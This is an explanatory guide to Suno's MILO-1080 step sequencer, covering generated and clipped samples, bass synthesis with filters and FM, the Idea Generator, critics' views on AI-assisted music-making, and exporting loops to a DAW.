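If the beatboxer makes 8 hits and the model returns 10, of which 7 match, the score is 14 / 18, or 0.78. The researchers counted a hit as matching if it fell within 30 milliseconds of the original, then repeated the calculation with a limit of 100 milliseconds. The 30-millisecond limit is more useful for dance music, because at 120 beats per minute a drum that is 100 milliseconds late has almost reached the next sixteenth-note step.

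MILO-1080 avoids this source of error for one-shots because the model generates only the sound, while the grid sets the rhythm. A generated snare lands on the beat unless the sample itself starts late. With loops, the model also controls the timing, so errors like those in the TRIA test can occur.

### What the v6 models mean for GEN

Suno's v6 models replaced all its earlier ones in September 2026, and Suno's *v6 FAQ* says new outputs can come only from v6. If GEN still works and depends on Suno's music models, it almost certainly runs on v6 now.

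Suno's *What's new in v6?* lists Sounds among the tools that v6 now powers, but does not mention MILO-1080. If GEN sends its prompts through Sounds, it would have switched to v6 automatically. If Suno's developers connected GEN directly to one of the retired models, someone would have had to update it, and experimental projects aren't always updated. GEN might also have always used its own small model, though no account of the tool suggests this.

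Of the three models in the v6 family, Suno describes v6 as reliable and precise, v6-wild as less predictable, and v6-mini as the fast version for everyone, including free users. The standard v6 sounds like the right choice for a plain snare, while v6-wild might suit the odd textures for which Wieduwilt recommends GEN. Suno's Create page has a menu for choosing a model, but Wieduwilt doesn't mention one in MILO-1080, so users may not be able to choose there.

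It's also unclear how much the older trade-off between length and crispness still applies. Chief product officer Jack Brody told Music Business Worldwide that Suno had trained v6 from scratch. He credited much of the improvement to the models' architecture and to preference tuning, but did not explain what had changed in the architecture. Shulman's *Introducing v6* (2026) promises higher quality and better understanding of musicians' language, but its examples are all about songs, such as giving a chorus to a gospel choir, and neither Shulman nor Brody mentioned isolated drum hits.

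The safest assumption for existing projects is that an old prompt will produce a different sound. Before Suno switched to its new models, its *Upcoming Changes FAQ* warned that remixes of old songs might sound different on them. It is uncertain whether Suno protects a snare generated inside MILO-1080 as it does the songs in a user's library, so a user who wants to keep one should export it as audio.

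### A hit from an earlier song

In CLIP mode, the user searches their Suno library, picks a song and marks the region to use as a sample. This should not require a new model run, since the audio already exists. CLIP also lets users keep using the sound of Suno's retired models, because a snare cut from a 2025 song remains exactly as it was.

Finding a usable hit takes more care than the search itself. Suppose the old song runs at 120 beats per minute, starts exactly on the first beat and uses the same rock bar. Its ninth bar begins at 16 seconds, and the snare on step 5 falls at 16.5. The next hi-hat comes on step 7, at 16.75 seconds. The user therefore has a quarter of a second, or 12,000 audio values, before another drum intrudes:

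```
Time (seconds)   16.50            16.75
Step             5        6       7
Sound            snare            hi-hat
                 + hi-hat
Region to cut    |----------------|
```

Even this region contains a hi-hat along with the snare, so the hi-hat track in the new beat would add a second one. The user can switch off the hi-hat track on steps 5 and 13 and let the sample supply the sound. Bass and vocals are harder to hide. If the snare sample includes half a sung word, that half-word repeats twice a bar, which may or may not suit the beat. A cleaner snare is easier to find in an intro or a break where the drums play alone, and Suno's stem separation can remove much of the other music first.

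If the region starts where the sound wave is far from zero, the sudden jump produces a click. Audio editors usually prevent this with a short fade, and two milliseconds (96 audio values) are often enough. Wieduwilt does not mention fades in MILO-1080, so if a sample clicks, the first thing to try is moving the start of the region slightly.

MILO-1080's Sample Lab is a panel with 16 slots for a whole drum kit. Load Pack opens a ready-made collection. Create Pack lets the user search the library and define regions from any song, so the kick could come from one song, the snare from another and a vocal shout from a third. Each filled slot shows its waveform, which makes silence at the start easier to spot. Wieduwilt doesn't explain how the slots connect to the 16 tracks. Since the numbers match, each slot may belong to one track, but the slots may equally be a shared collection that any track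 can use.

He calls this direct link to an AI music library unique among step sequencers. It mainly saves the user from having to download a Suno song and cut it up elsewhere before putting the sounds on the grid. But cutting hits out of finished records is one of the oldest techniques in hip-hop, and any hardware sampler can do it.

Suno also has a feature called Sample, which generates new music from a section of audio the user selects. With v6, the user can ask Suno in a single request to sample a riff, isolate the guitar and build a beat around it, and the model places the drums. CLIP instead plays the chosen audio itself on the steps the user has switched on, so it is the more direct tool for someone who wants a particular snare on step 5.

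### Loading the user's own audio

MusicRadar reports that MILO-1080 accepts the user's own files, which fits Suno's description of it, quoted by RouteNote, as "sample friendly" and "MIDI enabled". Neither article names the import button or lists the accepted file types. Wieduwilt's guide describes filling the Sample Lab only with ready-made packs and regions from the Suno library. The import control may be on the individual tracks or behind Load Pack.

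A short WAV file is the safest format to try, since it stores audio without lossy compression and web browsers can read it. It helps to trim the silence before the hit in an audio editor first. If the file doesn't load in MILO-1080, the user could upload it to Suno's main site, which accepts audio as a starting point for songs, and then look for it in CLIP. This would work only if the CLIP search includes uploads, and Wieduwilt mentions only songs generated with Suno.

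A loaded recording also helps the user judge GEN. The user can put a good recorded snare on one track and a generated one on another, give both the same steps, match their volume and mute them in turn. Matching the volume matters because people tend to prefer the louder of two sounds. If the generated snare still seems dull beside the recording, the user can play both together, using the recording for the attack and the generated sound for the tail.

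## Designing a bass sound on the built-in synthesizer

The rock bar still has no bass. A user could prompt for one, or set a track to SYN and build the sound from settings. MusicRadar calls the synthesizer "a basic two-oscillator affair" with frequency modulation (FM) and a multimode filter. Wieduwilt also lists a low-frequency oscillator (LFO) and unison controls. Neither source specifies the available waveforms or the units on the controls, so users may have to match values in hertz or cents by ear.

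No published account describes SYN as using a generative model. According to RouteNote, users create SYN's sounds "manually". Wieduwilt mentions "AI integration built into every track", but he probably means that the user can switch any track to GEN.

### Writing the line

In note mode, a SYN track shows a grid of named pitches such as C3, D3 and E3. A simple bassline in A minor can follow the kick on steps 1, 8 and 9:

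```
Step          1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15 16
C (65.4 Hz)   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  x  .  .  .  .  .
A (55 Hz)     x  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  x  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
G (49 Hz)     .  .  .  .  .  .  .  x  .  .  .  .  .  .  x  .
```

Hertz (Hz) means wave cycles per second. The G on step 8 leads up to the A on step 9, and the G on step 15 leads back to the start of the bar.

Music software numbers octaves in two ways. If middle C is C4, the A at 55 Hz is A1, but if middle C is C3, the same note is A0. Wieduwilt doesn't say which system MILO-1080 uses, but you can find out with a tuner app.

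He also doesn't describe a control for note length. At 120 beats per minute, a step lasts only about seven cycles of a 55 Hz wave. If every note stops after one step, the bass line will sound clipped, but the user can fill the gaps by repeating notes on neighboring steps.

### A sawtooth through a low-pass filter

Subtractive synthesis starts with a wave rich in overtones and filters some of them out. Overtones are the higher frequencies that sound along with a note's lowest frequency, the fundamental, and they largely determine its tone color. The sawtooth, a common choice for bass, is a wave that rises steadily and then drops instantly. It has overtones at every multiple of the fundamental, and the one at n times the fundamental has 1/n of the fundamental's strength. With a fundamental of 55 Hz, the overtone at 110 Hz is half as strong as the fundamental, and the one at 165 Hz is a third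 as strong.

Engineers compare such levels in decibels (dB). Every 6 dB down roughly halves the height of the wave, and an overtone of a sawtooth lies

```
20 x log10(n) dB
```

below the fundamental. The overtone at 880 Hz is 16 times the fundamental, so it starts 24 dB down. There are many of these weak high overtones, and together they make an unfiltered sawtooth buzz.

A multimode filter can remove different parts of the sound. Suno's *The Wavetable Synth in Studio*, a help page for the newer synthesizer in Suno's DAW, lists low-pass, high-pass, band-pass and notch types. A low-pass filter keeps the frequencies below a chosen point, the cutoff, and weakens those above it. A high-pass filter does the reverse, a band-pass filter keeps a middle range, and a notch filter removes a middle range. SYN's filter probably has at least the first three types, and a bass needs only the low-pass.

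Suppose the user sets the cutoff to 220 Hz. The filter's slope determines how quickly it weakens higher frequencies. Nobody has published the slope of SYN's filter, so this example assumes a common one, 12 dB per octave, and no resonance. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so 880 Hz is two octaves above the cutoff, and the filter reduces the overtone there by about 24 dB.

| Frequency | Level in the sawtooth | Change from the filter | Level after filtering |
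|---|---|---|---|
| 55 Hz | 0 dB | 0 dB | 0 dB |
| 110 Hz | -6 dB | about 0 dB | -6 dB |
| 220 Hz | -12 dB | -3 dB | -15 dB |
| 440 Hz | -18 dB | -12 dB | -30 dB |
| 880 Hz | -24 dB | -24 dB | -48 dB |

The overtone at 880 Hz falls from a sixteenth of the fundamental's strength to about 1/256, and the buzz becomes a round, dark bass. With a filter slope of 24 dB per octave, the same overtone would be 72 dB below the fundamental, and the bass would sound even darker.

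A dark bass can be inaudible on a laptop. Small speakers reproduce very little at 55 Hz, so listeners hear the note mostly through its overtones from about 200 Hz upward, which this filter weakens. Someone working on headphones should check the sound on a small speaker and raise the cutoff if the bass line can't be heard.

Resonance boosts the frequencies around the cutoff, which makes the filter more audible but can also make a bassline uneven. With high resonance and the cutoff near 220 Hz, the A stands out more than the C because it has an overtone at exactly 220 Hz, while the C's nearest overtones are at 196 and 262 Hz.

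### Detuning the second oscillator

One filtered sawtooth sounds thin and static. The second oscillator can thicken it by playing the same note slightly out of tune. Musicians measure small differences in pitch in cents, with 100 cents to a semitone. Raising the second oscillator by 10 cents gives

```
55 x 2^(10 / 1200) = 55.32 Hz
```

The two waves now drift in and out of step 0.32 times a second, so the fundamental swells and fades about once every three seconds, an effect called beating. Higher overtones beat faster. The pair near 880 Hz beats about five times a second, which gives the sound its shimmer.

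The slow beat is a problem in a bass because, if both oscillators are equally loud, their fundamentals cancel at the low point of each beat and the music loses its low end. Turning the second oscillator down to half strength prevents this, because the combined fundamental then varies between 0.5 and 1.5 times the first oscillator's, rather than between 0 and 2.

The audible effect of detuning also depends on whether SYN restarts both waves on every note. If it does, a one-step note ends before the waves drift noticeably apart, so detuning changes little. If the oscillators run continuously, some notes will be weaker than others. Repeating one note for several bars shows which is the case.

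Unison stacks several slightly detuned copies of each oscillator, which suits a broad lead melody. On a bass, each extra copy adds another slow beat to the fundamental, so a single voice is the better starting point.

### Moving the filter with the LFO

An LFO is an oscillator too slow to hear as a note. Universal Audio's *Anthem Analog Synthesizer Manual*, written for another instrument, explains that the LFO makes no sound itself but changes other settings, such as pitch, to create vibrato. Wieduwilt doesn't list what SYN's LFO can control. If it can control the filter cutoff, the user can make the filter open and close in rhythm on the bass.

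At 120 beats per minute, an LFO that completes one cycle per beat runs at 2 Hz. If it moves the cutoff between 220 and 880 Hz, the filter reduces the overtone at 880 Hz by 24 dB when the cutoff is lowest and by 3 dB when it is highest. The overtone therefore rises and falls by 21 dB twice a second, which produces the "wobble" heard in much electronic dance music.

The LFO rate has to match the tempo closely. At 120 BPM, an LFO set to 2.05 Hz instead of 2 Hz drifts by a full cycle every 20 seconds, or ten bars, so the wobble gradually moves off the beat and back. Some synthesizers can lock the LFO to the tempo, but whether SYN can is undocumented.

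Neither MusicRadar nor Wieduwilt mentions an envelope, the control that shapes each note from start to end, so SYN may not let users adjust this shape. That would limit its bass sounds, because a plucked bass string starts bright and quickly becomes duller, and synthesizers normally imitate this with an envelope on the filter.

### Frequency modulation

FM creates overtones instead of removing them. One oscillator, the modulator, rapidly raises and lowers the frequency of another, the carrier. According to Simon Fraser University's *Tutorial for Frequency Modulation Synthesis*, listeners hear siren-like changes in pitch when the modulator runs at 1 to 20 Hz, as an LFO does, and a new tone color when it runs above about 30 Hz.

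John Chowning (1973), in *The Synthesis of Complex Audio Spectra by Means of Frequency Modulation*, showed how musicians could control that color with very few settings. For a carrier at frequency c and a modulator at frequency m, both sine waves (which have no overtones of their own), the new frequencies, or sidebands, appear at

```
c + m,  c + 2m,  c + 3m, ...
c - m,  c - 2m,  c - 3m, ...
```

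The modulation index determines how many sidebands are strong enough to affect the sound. It is the carrier's largest shift from its normal frequency, divided by the modulating frequency, m. An index of zero leaves a plain sine wave. As the index rises, the carrier loses energy to more and more sidebands.

For a bass on A, the user could set both oscillators to sine waves at 55 Hz. The upper sidebands fall at 110, 165 and 220 Hz, the same places as the overtones of a sawtooth. The lower ones fall at 0, -55 and -110 Hz. A negative frequency sounds the same as a positive one with its wave turned upside down, so those sidebands fold back and add to the others or partly cancel them. Chowning's equations give these strengths relative to the fundamental:

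| Frequency | Sawtooth | FM, index 1 | FM, index 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 Hz | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 Hz | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 165 Hz | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 220 Hz | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

At index 1 the bass is full but smooth, because the overtones fade quickly after the first. At index 3 it growls.

Changing the ratio between the oscillators changes which overtones appear. With the modulator at 110 Hz, Chowning's rules give only odd multiples of 55 Hz (55, 165, 275 and so on), which sounds hollow. A modulator at 77.8 Hz, the carrier frequency times the square root of 2, produces frequencies such as 22.8, 100.6 and 132.8 Hz. These don't belong to any single note, so the sound is metallic and makes a poor bassline.

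Yamaha commercialized FM synthesis in 1983 with the DX7, the first commercial digital synthesizer according to *Frequency Modulation (FM) Synthesis* from CCRMA, the Stanford music center that Chowning founded. The DX7 had no filters, as the textbook chapter *Principles of Audio-rate FM Synthesis* notes. SYN has both FM and a low-pass filter, so a user can make a growling FM bass and then soften it with the filter.

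In SYN, the second oscillator is probably the modulator, although neither review confirms it. If so, the 10 cents of detuning would shift every sideband, so it should be set back to zero before trying FM. FM between two sawtooths also produces far more sidebands than Chowning's example and can quickly turn to noise. For this rock bar, the detuned sawtooths without FM are safer.

### The mixer and the track effects

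The SEQ button switches between the step grid and the mixer, where each track has a volume fader, a left-right pan control, and buttons to mute it or hear it alone. The bass belongs in the center, so that both speakers reproduce it equally. Its level is easiest to judge with the drums playing.

Wieduwilt lists nine effects that users can add to a track and stack. They work on any sound source, so a user can also filter a bass made in GEN. The caption to his screenshot of the menu names only eight, without auto pan. Three are useful on this bass, in the following order:

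- **Distortion** flattens the peaks of the wave, which creates new overtones. It comes after the synthesizer's own filter, so a small amount restores some of the upper frequencies that small speakers need.
- **EQ** raises or lowers chosen ranges of frequency. The kick and bass play together on steps 1, 8 and 9, and many kicks are strongest near 55 Hz too. Lowering that range by a few decibels on one of the two tracks keeps them from booming.
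- **A compressor** reduces differences in loudness. With a threshold of -20 dB and a ratio of 4:1, a note that reaches -12 dB is 8 dB over the threshold and comes out only 2 dB over, at -18 dB. A note at -20 dB passes unchanged. The gap between the two notes shrinks from 8 dB to 2, which helps to even out the beating of the oscillators.

The other effects suit melodies and background sounds better. Delay repeats a sound, tremolo varies its loudness, and auto pan moves it between the speakers. A phaser sweeps notches through the overtones, chorus thickens the sound with a wavering copy, and the separate filter effect can darken or thin any track.

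The list doesn't include reverb. Wieduwilt wrote in March that MILO-1080 offered more effects than Suno Studio, but Suno's *Studio 2.0 is here* (2026) announced reverb and other effects for Studio in August, so his comparison is out of date.

### Chorus on the full mix

After the mixer, the combined sound passes through the master effects. MusicRadar doesn't name them, but Wieduwilt shows the path as MIX, CHO, OUT and describes one effect, a chorus, in detail. The chorus combines the music with a copy whose delay keeps changing by a few milliseconds. Rate sets how fast the delay changes, and Depth sets how much. Feedback sends part of the output back through the effect, and Mix sets the balance between the original and the copy.

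For "subtle width", he suggests a rate of 1.5 Hz, a depth of 40%, feedback of 30% and a mix of 50%. Those settings are risky for music with a strong bass. One cycle at 55 Hz lasts 18.2 milliseconds. When the chorus delay reaches half of that, 9.1 milliseconds, the delayed copy's fundamental moves in the opposite direction to the original's and largely cancels it. Chorus delays are often close to this length, so the bass could weaken with every sweep. Turning Mix down to 10 or 15% reduces the problem, and adding chorus only to the tracks that need it avoids it completely.

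### Settings compared with prompts

A prompt such as "warm, round synth bass" may produce a good sound faster than these steps, particularly for a beginner. But the synthesizer makes it easier to change one quality of the sound. If a generated bass is slightly too dull, a new prompt may change its attack and length as well as its brightness, and repeating the old prompt may not bring back the first sound. In SYN, raising the cutoff from 220 to 440 Hz makes the overtone at 880 Hz about 12 dB louder without changing the notes or tuning.

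However, the user has to know that a dull sound needs a higher cutoff and that a bass that fades every three seconds has too much detuning. With Studio 2.0's synthesizer, users can avoid much of this difficulty by describing a sound in the chat bar, having the software set the controls, and then adjusting them by hand. No account of SYN mentions a similar feature.

Wieduwilt describes snapshots that save a whole session, but no way to save a SYN sound separately. A user can still easily reuse this bass in another session by writing down its settings: two sawtooths 10 cents apart, the second at half strength, through a low-pass filter at 220 Hz.

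## Generating a whole arrangement

So far, the user has placed every drum hit and bass note of the rock bar by hand. The Idea Generator can fill the grid instead. The user still has to decide how often each patch repeats and in what order, so MusicRadar overstates the results when it describes them as "entire arrangements".

### From a style to a filled grid

The Idea Generator is in the "Tools & Generation" panel, under Ideas. Wieduwilt gives the only step-by-step account of it. The user first types a style into a search field or picks one from a menu of genres and subgenres, such as Ambient and then Ambient Dub. The user then chooses Beats, Melodies or Both, sets a key and scale, and asks for 1 to 10 patches. Clicking Generate fills the tracks with step patterns. Wieduwilt says a full sketch takes less than a minute.

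He suggests C natural minor for darker electronic music. That would be a mistake for anyone adding to the rock bar, whose bassline uses A, C and G:

```
C natural minor    C   D   Eb  F   G   Ab  Bb
A natural minor    A   B   C   D   E   F   G
```

A melody in C natural minor could clash with the bass on steps 1 and 9, because that key has an A flat where the bassline has an A. A natural minor contains all three bass notes, so the right settings for this bar are Melodies, A and natural minor. A snapshot of the session is worth saving first, because Wieduwilt doesn't say whether the generator changes existing patterns.

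The generated patterns are ordinary steps, so the user can delete a note, move it or change its loudness just as in a hand-made beat. Correcting a wrong bass note takes a click, which is easier than in a generated song, where the bass is mixed with everything else and the user has to edit the audio or generate again.

Wieduwilt recommends generating four to six patches at once to get variations for a verse, chorus and bridge, but he doesn't say how similar the patches are. They could work as parts of one song if they share a bassline or a drum pattern. If the generator creates each one independently, they may have little in common beyond their key.

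It's also unclear which sounds the generated tracks play, and whether the generator sets the tempo or adds effects. Effects matter at least as much as the notes in Ambient Dub, because the style depends heavily on echo. If the generator doesn't add echo, the user can put MILO-1080's delay effect on a chord track. A common dub setting repeats the sound after three sixteenth-note steps, or about 0.56 seconds at 80 beats per minute.

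### Fixed rules or a learned model

Suno has not explained how the Idea Generator writes its patterns. Suno's song models probably don't write them, because those models produce audio and a step grid needs a list of notes. Suno would have to generate audio and then transcribe it into steps. This is possible, since Suno Studio can convert audio to MIDI, but it would be a roundabout way to write a drum pattern.

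Fixed rules would be much simpler. Here is an invented set for Ambient Dub in C natural minor:

```
Kick    Play step 1. In half of all patches, also play step 11.
Chord   Play C minor on steps 3, 7, 11 and 15.
Bass    Choose 3, 4 or 5 steps. On each, play C, Eb, F or G.
```

There are 560 ways to choose three steps out of 16. With four possible notes on each step, that makes 560 x 4 x 4 x 4 = 35,840 basslines. Choosing four steps allows another 465,920, and choosing five allows 4,472,832. The optional kick doubles the total to almost ten million patches. Getting a new pattern on every click therefore doesn't show that a learned model generated them.

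Another possibility is a language model, which could write a pattern as text by listing the active steps for each track. It would have learned a genre's typical patterns from examples, so nobody would need to write rules for them. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that Suno already uses language models to write lyrics.

The evidence points to rules or stored patterns. Suno's description of MILO-1080, quoted by RouteNote, includes the word "procedural", which programmers use for content generated by rules. Users also pick a style from a menu instead of writing a prompt. And MusicRadar's reviewer seems to have tried the Idea Generator without the paid credits needed to generate sounds, which suggests that it doesn't run an expensive audio model. It could still use a language model, because a menu choice can serve as input to one, and Suno might not charge for a cheap request.

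Users can look for stored patterns by generating a single patch several times with identical settings. Suppose Suno keeps ten patterns for a style and picks one at random. The chance of seeing at least one repeat in five attempts is

```
1 - (10 x 9 x 8 x 7 x 6) / 10^5 = 0.70
```

With 100 stored patterns, the chance of a repeat falls to about 10%, so a lack of repeats proves little. Another test is to change the key from C to D. If an earlier pattern comes back with every note two semitones higher, the generator is probably transposing a stored pattern.

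### Reviews

MusicRadar's reviewer "didn't have much luck" with the Idea Generator but didn't say whether it failed to work or produced dull patterns, so the review is weak evidence about the feature's quality. The reviewer also objected to the concept itself, asking where the fun is if the instrument makes the music.

MusicRadar liked the rest of MILO-1080 better. It called it a fun little sequencer, more sophisticated than expected, and liked its Euclidean and probability features, but predicted that it would convert few critics of AI music. TechRadar similarly thought Suno Studio was great for tuning up music but wouldn't choose it to compose it.

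Somebody who has never programmed a beat can choose Ambient Dub in the Idea Generator and get one, though improving it still requires an understanding of the grid. Two warnings that MILO is not for beginners are right about the blank grid. The broadcaster Alan Cross wrote in *If you're using AI as a music-making tool* that MILO is not for people who don't know what a step sequencer is, though his short note gives no sign that he tried it. Donoghue told Music Ally that a step sequencer is not for casual users.

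Donoghue, whom RouteNote calls a developer, is better known for his work in music streaming. He founded Playlists.net, which Warner Music bought in 2014, and then ran Warner's playlist brand Topsify, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming and playlisting expert Kieron Donoghue signs up as MBW's new columnist*. The same site's *Former Warner streaming exec launches artist-friendly record label* reports that he started an independent label after leaving Warner. RouteNote probably calls him a developer because he built SunoCharts, a prototype showing how people could track trends and prompts on Suno if the company opened its data to outside programs.

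There is no evidence that Donoghue works for Suno. The two career profiles don't mention the company, but they appear to predate it. RouteNote mentions no connection apart from the prototype. He has some interest in Suno's plans, because a full version of SunoCharts would need access to Suno's data. But he also warned that opening the data could create legal risks for Suno, which makes him sound more like an independent observer than a promoter.

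Reactions from ordinary users are harder to find. In Suno's "Friends with MILO" playlist, the prompts that name Milo refer to the robot character, not the sequencer. Many are for complete songs with singers, and one is for a composition that avoids loops, although MILO-1080 is a loop sequencer. Some entrants may have used MILO-1080, but nothing on the page shows it.

### Effort and enjoyment

In January 2025, more than a year before MILO-1080 appeared, Shulman said on the podcast 20VC that making music is "not really enjoyable" now because it takes so much time and practice. The host, Harry Stebbings, compared it to running, according to Whiskey Riff's *It's not really enjoyable to make music* (2025). Few people enjoy sore feet and burning lungs, but runners still say they love running. Shulman replied that most people drop out.

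Mixmag's *CEO of AI music app Suno criticised* reports that musicians were angry and that Shulman admitted he had expressed himself badly. Music In Africa's *Suno CEO revises comments on music creation, outlines AI platform plans* quotes his 2026 interview with Billboard, in which he said, "I really wish I had chosen different words."

In an article for The Verge, copied on the unofficial site The Verge Today, Terrence O'Brien argues that cheap instruments and free software had already made music-making available to almost everyone, and that Suno adds a way to avoid developing skill and creative instincts. Esmer (2026), a musician, raises the same objection in *Suno AI Review 2026*. Esmer values the slow, frustrating work of turning a half-formed feeling into music, and saw prompting as a way to skip it. Esmer still felt this way after three months of using Suno, but did find uses for it.

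Shulman now argues that making music is itself the entertainment. He told Sequoia Capital that on any given day 90% of Suno's users create something, mostly with no plan to take it elsewhere. He compared this to cooking, which people enjoy even when they could get a better meal at a restaurant.

The comparison suits the step grid better than the Idea Generator. People who cook for pleasure like chopping, tasting and adjusting, and a machine that served dinner in under a minute would leave them little to do. Shulman also said that some of his fondest memories are of making music with friends, and even practice was great fun. The 90% figure counts a one-line prompt as creation and leaves out people who got bored with prompting and stopped using Suno, so it doesn't settle the matter.

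However, O'Brien's objection is too sweeping, because users can edit what the tool generates. A user might generate four patches, discard three, then rewrite the last one's bassline and move its kick, using judgment at every stage. A beginner can also see on the grid how the kick, chords and bass fit together, which is much harder to work out from a finished recording. People who freeze in front of an empty grid can skip the least enjoyable part of the work and still do the rest themselves.

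The objection is much stronger against a user who exports the first result unchanged. That user has chosen a style, a type of pattern, a key, a scale and a number of patches. With six patches of 16 tracks and 16 steps each, those five choices determine the contents of 6 x 16 x 16 = 1,536 cells.

### Guidance and the sense of authorship

Shulman also told Sequoia Capital that the best music will always require human guidance, because music has no right answers and listeners care about who is delivering it. The Idea Generator accepts very little guidance before it runs. Wieduwilt lists no setting for how busy the drums should be or how wide a melody's range should be, so users have to give most of their guidance afterwards, by editing.

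Other pattern generators accept more direction at the start. Seed, a tool in the DAW Ableton Live 12, lets the user limit the pitch range and the number of simultaneous notes. Sound On Sound's reviewer restricted it to one note at a time within a fourth or a fifth and got "pretty convincing riffs".

Some arithmetic helps to explain why a narrow range works. If a program picks each note at random from n neighboring notes of a scale, with equal chances, the average distance between one note and the next is

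```
(n² - 1) / (3n) scale steps
```

In C natural minor, the fifth from C to G contains five notes, and the average move is 1.6 scale steps. Two octaves contain 15 notes, and the average move is about 5 steps. Small moves are easier to follow and remember, while constant large leaps tend to sound aimless. If the Idea Generator produces a melody that jumps around too much, the user can often improve it by moving the stray notes an octave closer to their neighbors.

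Control over the generator may also affect whether people feel the music is theirs. Suno emphasizes this feeling when it promotes its other tools. Music Week's *Suno launches Studio 2.0 with MIDI support and AI chat bar* quotes Phipps, the product manager, saying Studio helps users reach "a finished work you can call your own".

Ryan Louie and colleagues tested the effect of giving users more control in *Novice-AI Music Co-Creation via AI-Steering Tools for Deep Generative Models* (2020). They first watched beginners use an existing AI composition tool and found that it could overwhelm them with the amount of music it produced at once, and that its unpredictability frustrated them. They then built an interface that let users limit generation to particular voices, choose between several alternatives, ask for something more or less similar to an example, and push the music towards happy or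 sad.

In the main experiment, 21 beginners composed with these controls and with a conventional interface. They reported more control and a stronger sense of ownership with the extra tools. These self-reports don't show that the music was better, and experienced producers might respond differently. But the early problem of too much music at once could plausibly affect anyone who asks the Idea Generator for ten patches of beats and melodies.

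A more manageable approach is to generate one patch with Beats selected, edit the drums until they sound right, and save a snapshot. The user can then generate Melodies for the same patch. If the second run overwrites the drums, the snapshot still has them.

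## Moving a loop into Suno Studio or another program

The rock bar now has drums and a bassline, and the next step is to finish it in a DAW. MILO-1080 can't run as a plugin, so the user has to export the bar and import it into the DAW. Wieduwilt lists three ways to save: a snapshot, a WAV file and a MIDI file.

### What each kind of save keeps

A snapshot lets the user reopen the session in MILO-1080 later, and should restore the patterns, sounds and effects in editable form. But there is no sign that any other program can open a snapshot, and it would be useless if Suno closed the experiment.

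A WAV file contains the finished mix, so the generated snare and the synthesized bass sound exactly as they did in the browser, but all the instruments are now one recording. Anything left to chance also becomes fixed in the export. If two of the four quiet hi-hats happen to play during a one-bar export, the same two play on every repeat. Exporting eight bars keeps more of the variation.

A MIDI file contains only the notes. The rock bar has 18: three kicks, two snares, eight hi-hats and five bass notes. The user can change any of the notes in the next program but has to supply every sound again.

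| Part of the bar | Snapshot | WAV | MIDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and velocity | Editable | Fixed in the audio | Editable |
| Generated snare | Kept | Mixed with the rest | Lost |
| Bass settings | Editable | Fixed in the audio | Lost |
| Effects and levels | Editable | Fixed in the audio | Lost |
| Works in a DAW | No | Yes | Yes |

Swing may or may not survive a MIDI export. MIDI files measure time in ticks, and at the common resolution of 480 ticks per beat, a sixteenth-note step is 120 ticks long. The extra kick on step 8 then starts at tick 840 without swing, or at tick 880 with the two-thirds swing setting. If the exported kick is at 840, the user has to add swing again in the DAW. If it is already at 880, adding the DAW's swing could delay it a second time.

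Probability is harder to transfer, because a standard MIDI file has no field for the chance that a note plays. MILO-1080 must either write all four quiet hi-hats into the file or write only the ones that play in one random pass. If it writes all four, the user can set the 60% chance again in a DAW that supports probability.

### Separate tracks for mixing

A producer usually wants the kick, snare, hi-hat and bass on separate tracks, but Wieduwilt mentions only a mixed WAV. If the solo buttons in MILO-1080's mixer also affect the export, the user can solo and export one track at a time. The four files will be the same length, so they will line up when they start at the same point in the DAW. It's best to turn off the master chorus before exporting, or its effect becomes part of every file.

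The other option is stem separation, in which a model splits a finished mix into its parts. Suno offers three kinds. Auto Split sorts a song into 12 categories, and Split from Mix pulls out one instrument and leaves everything else as a second stem. Advanced Split lets subscribers to Premier, the top plan, choose from nearly 100 instruments.

The kick and bass in this bar overlap in time and pitch, so the separation model has to estimate how much of the low end belongs to each. That makes the bar a difficult case for Suno's promise of stems "free from artifacts". Soloing the tracks avoids the problem, so separation makes more sense for an old mix whose session is gone.

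Exporting a one-bar loop cuts off any echo that continues into the next bar. For example, if a snare hit on step 13 has a delay that repeats every three steps, the first echo falls on step 16 and the second on step 3 of the next bar. The second echo is then missing every time the file repeats. To include it, the user can export two bars and keep only the second bar, which contains the echo from the first.

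### Rebuilding the bar in a DAW

MIDI identifies each drum by a note number. Under a widely used convention, 36 is the kick, 38 the snare and 42 the closed hi-hat. If MILO-1080 writes other numbers, the DAW's drum kit may play a cowbell instead of the kick, or nothing. Moving each row of notes to the right number fixes this.

The generated snare has to come from the soloed WAV. The user can cut out one hit, load it into the DAW's sampler and trigger it with the MIDI notes. The bass is easy to approximate on almost any synthesizer from its written settings, though another maker's filter will sound slightly different. The mixed WAV is still useful as a reference for the levels and effects.

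MusicRadar reports that MILO-1080 can also load MIDI files, so a user could write a bassline in a DAW and add generated drums in the browser. A part played by hand may lose some of its timing when imported, because a step grid has no obvious place for a note that falls between two steps.

### Which plans include MIDI export

Wieduwilt says that MIDI export depends on the subscription but doesn't name the plan. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), an archived excerpt of Suno's wording, lists "MIDI export" among the extras of Premier, next to Suno Studio. The entry probably refers to export from Studio rather than from MILO-1080. The list of plans in Suno's *Start making music for free* doesn't include MIDI export.

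Premier subscribers have the best chance of getting the file. Those on the cheaper Pro plan should try exporting one bar before building a whole song around the feature. If the export fails, copying 18 notes into a DAW by hand takes only a few minutes, but copying ten busy patches would take much longer.

### From WavTool to Studio 2.0

Suno's move into production software began with its purchase of WavTool, a browser-based DAW with stem separation and automatic MIDI generation. Suno announced the acquisition on 26 June 2025, one day after its rival Udio released a visual editor, according to Music Business Worldwide's *AI music platform Suno acquires WavTool, moving into DAW market*.

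aggregoctt's *Suno snaps up WavTool for its AI music editing tools*, a reposted TechCrunch story, says that Suno had bought WavTool a few months before announcing the deal and that WavTool had gone offline in November. The reporter suspected that Suno had timed the announcement deliberately, because a country musician had sued Suno that month. Most of WavTool's employees joined Suno, which said the core team held leading positions in product and engineering.

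Suno Studio followed in September 2025, built on WavTool's technology. Studio put clips on a multitrack timeline and could generate new drums, vocals or synthesizer parts to fit them. Shulman said it "intentionally does not prescribe workflows", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno just launched its own DAW*. The first version had no tracks for editing notes. Its MIDI export transcribed existing audio, at ten credits per stem according to Suno's *Exporting from Studio*.

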